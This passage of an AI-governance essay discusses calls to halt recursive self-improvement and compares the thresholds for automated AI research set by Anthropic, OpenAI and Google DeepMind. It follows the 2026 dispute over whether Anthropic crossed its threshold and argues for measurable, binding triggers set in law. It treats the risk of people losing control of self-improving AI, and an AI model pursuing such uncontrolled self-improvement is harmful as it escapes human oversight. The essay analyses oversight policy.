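Other people want companies to stop now. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, who says Anthropic should "immediately stop the drive for RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and push for laws that make its competitors stop too. He and Tegmark, the institute's chair, expect people to lose control of systems that build their own successors. The institute also quotes Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, who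 puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent. The psychologist Steven Pinker, several Nobel laureates and others signed a related statement. The part the institute quotes calls for curbing Anthropic's influence and rejecting its "reckless bid for technological dominance", a broader demand than a halt to self-improvement.

The best argument for stopping now is that the decisive evidence might arrive too late to act on. If Hubinger's figure is even roughly right, the decision rule supports a very expensive precaution. The argument is weakest on *e*, because a halt by one company might achieve little, which is why Aguirre also asks for legislation, and a halt by all of them would need some way to catch companies that cheat.

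Anthropic accepts part of this argument. In June 2026 it said that the world should have the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the company offered arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Stokel-Walker that the call was not genuine and that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown. *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, says Anthropic was "absolutely right" to warn but understated both the risks and the difficulty of controlling them.

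### The companies' thresholds

People who disagree about whether to stop now might still agree on what would make them stop later. A trigger is an observation, agreed in advance, that obliges someone to take a stated precaution. The three leading American developers have each published thresholds for automated AI research. The table summarises the most demanding ones, taken from OpenAI's framework of April 2025, Google DeepMind's of September 2025 and Anthropic's of July 2026.

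| Company | What would cross the threshold | What the company then plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further; or AI could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost | Pursue a list of safety goals, get an outside review if its risk report is heavily redacted, and delay development in some competitive situations |
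| OpenAI | A new generation of models takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months; or an AI agent surpasses human research scientists | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | AI makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past; or AI could replace any of its AI research teams at a similar cost | Tighten security and review the safety case before release or large-scale internal use |

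OpenAI's higher threshold requires a much greater acceleration than Anthropic's, but OpenAI promises a much stronger response if a model crosses it. A model crosses OpenAI's lower threshold if it is as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Crossing the lower threshold requires better security but not a halt.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines doubled progress as two years' worth of progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing power normally give a ninefold gain in a year, doubled progress would give an 81-fold gain. The company compares the current pace with the pace it would expect if AI contributed little to research, and with the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models while AI contributed little.

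Crossing the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to pause. The company promises to delay development if it is clearly ahead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if all its close competitors have stronger safeguards, until it matches them. It makes no such promise for a close race between careless competitors, which may be the most dangerous case. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

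### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

Anthropic has had trouble deciding what would count as crossing its threshold. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of the threshold, but that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy. In April it clarified that crossing the new threshold would require doubling the pace of AI progress, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough.

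In July Anthropic changed the definition again. Under the new definition, the threshold is not crossed if AI contributes more and more to research but progress stays steady because everything else is getting harder. Anthropic's reason is that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold should detect the start of dramatic self-improvement. The distinction is sensible, but it also makes the threshold harder to cross. The change took effect on 8 July, a week before the date of the models assessed in the company's August risk report.

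In that report, Anthropic publicly estimated the speed-up from AI at less than twofold, but privately acknowledged that it might be higher. According to Brinsa, the company thought its private central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

After reading the private version, METR judged that the models of 15 July posed a low risk but might already have crossed the early warning threshold. Both can be true, because an early warning threshold is useful only if models cross it before they become dangerous.

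The dispute became public in November. In a filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* that the company told TechCrunch its current models had not crossed the threshold. On 5 November, METR published its estimate that progress had roughly doubled. The next day, Cotra wrote that, from her reading of the estimate and the policy, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

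Cotra has a good case on causation. The policy requires only that automation could plausibly account for much of the doubling, and METR thinks AI probably accounts for most of it. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck, which supports the additional condition that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

It is much harder to say whether progress has doubled. The main public estimate is 1.9, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the errors are roughly symmetrical in percentage terms, the chance that the true figure is above two is between 35 and 55 per cent. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger than it is. The policy's comparison with the fastest earlier period is meant to prevent this, but outsiders cannot check that comparison without the private data.

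In November, Cotra had reasonable grounds for her view, and Anthropic could reasonably say that nobody had shown a doubling. The policy leaves the decision to Anthropic without specifying how sure it must be.

### What makes a trigger work

A useful trigger has to be measurable. Besides setting a number, the company should fix the baseline, the tests, the method of analysis and the uncertainty it will accept before anyone sees the result. Otherwise people will argue about the definition when they should be acting on it. An outside body such as METR could do the calculation, but Kinniment and colleagues find that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure, so any chosen test may soon be out of date.

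Measurement uncertainty also affects where the trigger should be. To have at least a 95 per cent chance of noticing a true doubling, with errors about as large as those in the estimate of 1.9, a company would have to act when the estimate reached about 1.5. This would cause more false alarms, since a true figure of 1.5 would set off the trigger about half the time, so the first response should take little effort. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's own estimate had reached at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report, so a trigger set there would have gone off in September.

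The trigger must also leave enough time to respond. If measuring the pace takes three months and preparing the safeguards takes six, the trigger must come at least nine months before the danger. If AI progress had doubled in pace, those nine months would bring as much progress as 18 months did before. Britain's feed ban had no such margin, and cattle infected before it kept falling ill for years.

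Signs that appear before the pace changes would give more time to act. In its May 2026 review, METR recommended that Anthropic publish more of these leading indicators and ask larger samples of staff more precise questions. Google DeepMind also sets its alert levels below its real thresholds to gain time. Anthropic writes in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder consequences, and the November dispute is a good reason to do so.

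The hardest requirement is that the trigger be binding. Anthropic once had a trigger that was meant to bind. Under its original policy, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model was safe. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, and one executive said unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that the company also abandoned a promise not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, defended the change because he thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and ambitious goals work better.

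GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that, at the threshold for automated research, Anthropic still commits to pursue the goals in its published safety roadmap, whatever its competitors do. But Anthropic can revise those goals. One concerned isolated computer networks, which Anthropic now doubts are feasible within the next year or two. That may be an honest change of mind, but a precaution that a company can revise when it proves difficult is weaker than the word "trigger" implies.

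The last row of the opening table supports Karnofsky's argument. If one company pausing alone would remove almost no risk, its promise to pause is expensive to keep, and it will be tempted to break it. The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's statement that it may relax its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. But if every company makes its precautions depend on what the others do, they could all cross their thresholds without any of them stopping.

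The incentives to continue are also growing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing to mean that self-improvement is its core business plan and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. A company in that position would be a poor sole judge of whether its trigger has been met. A law could give the decision to a regulator and apply the same threshold to every developer in the country, which would make a pause more effective and let each company lose less ground by pausing. Binding developers abroad would require an agreement between governments and some way to verify it, and governments should negotiate both before anyone crosses the threshold.
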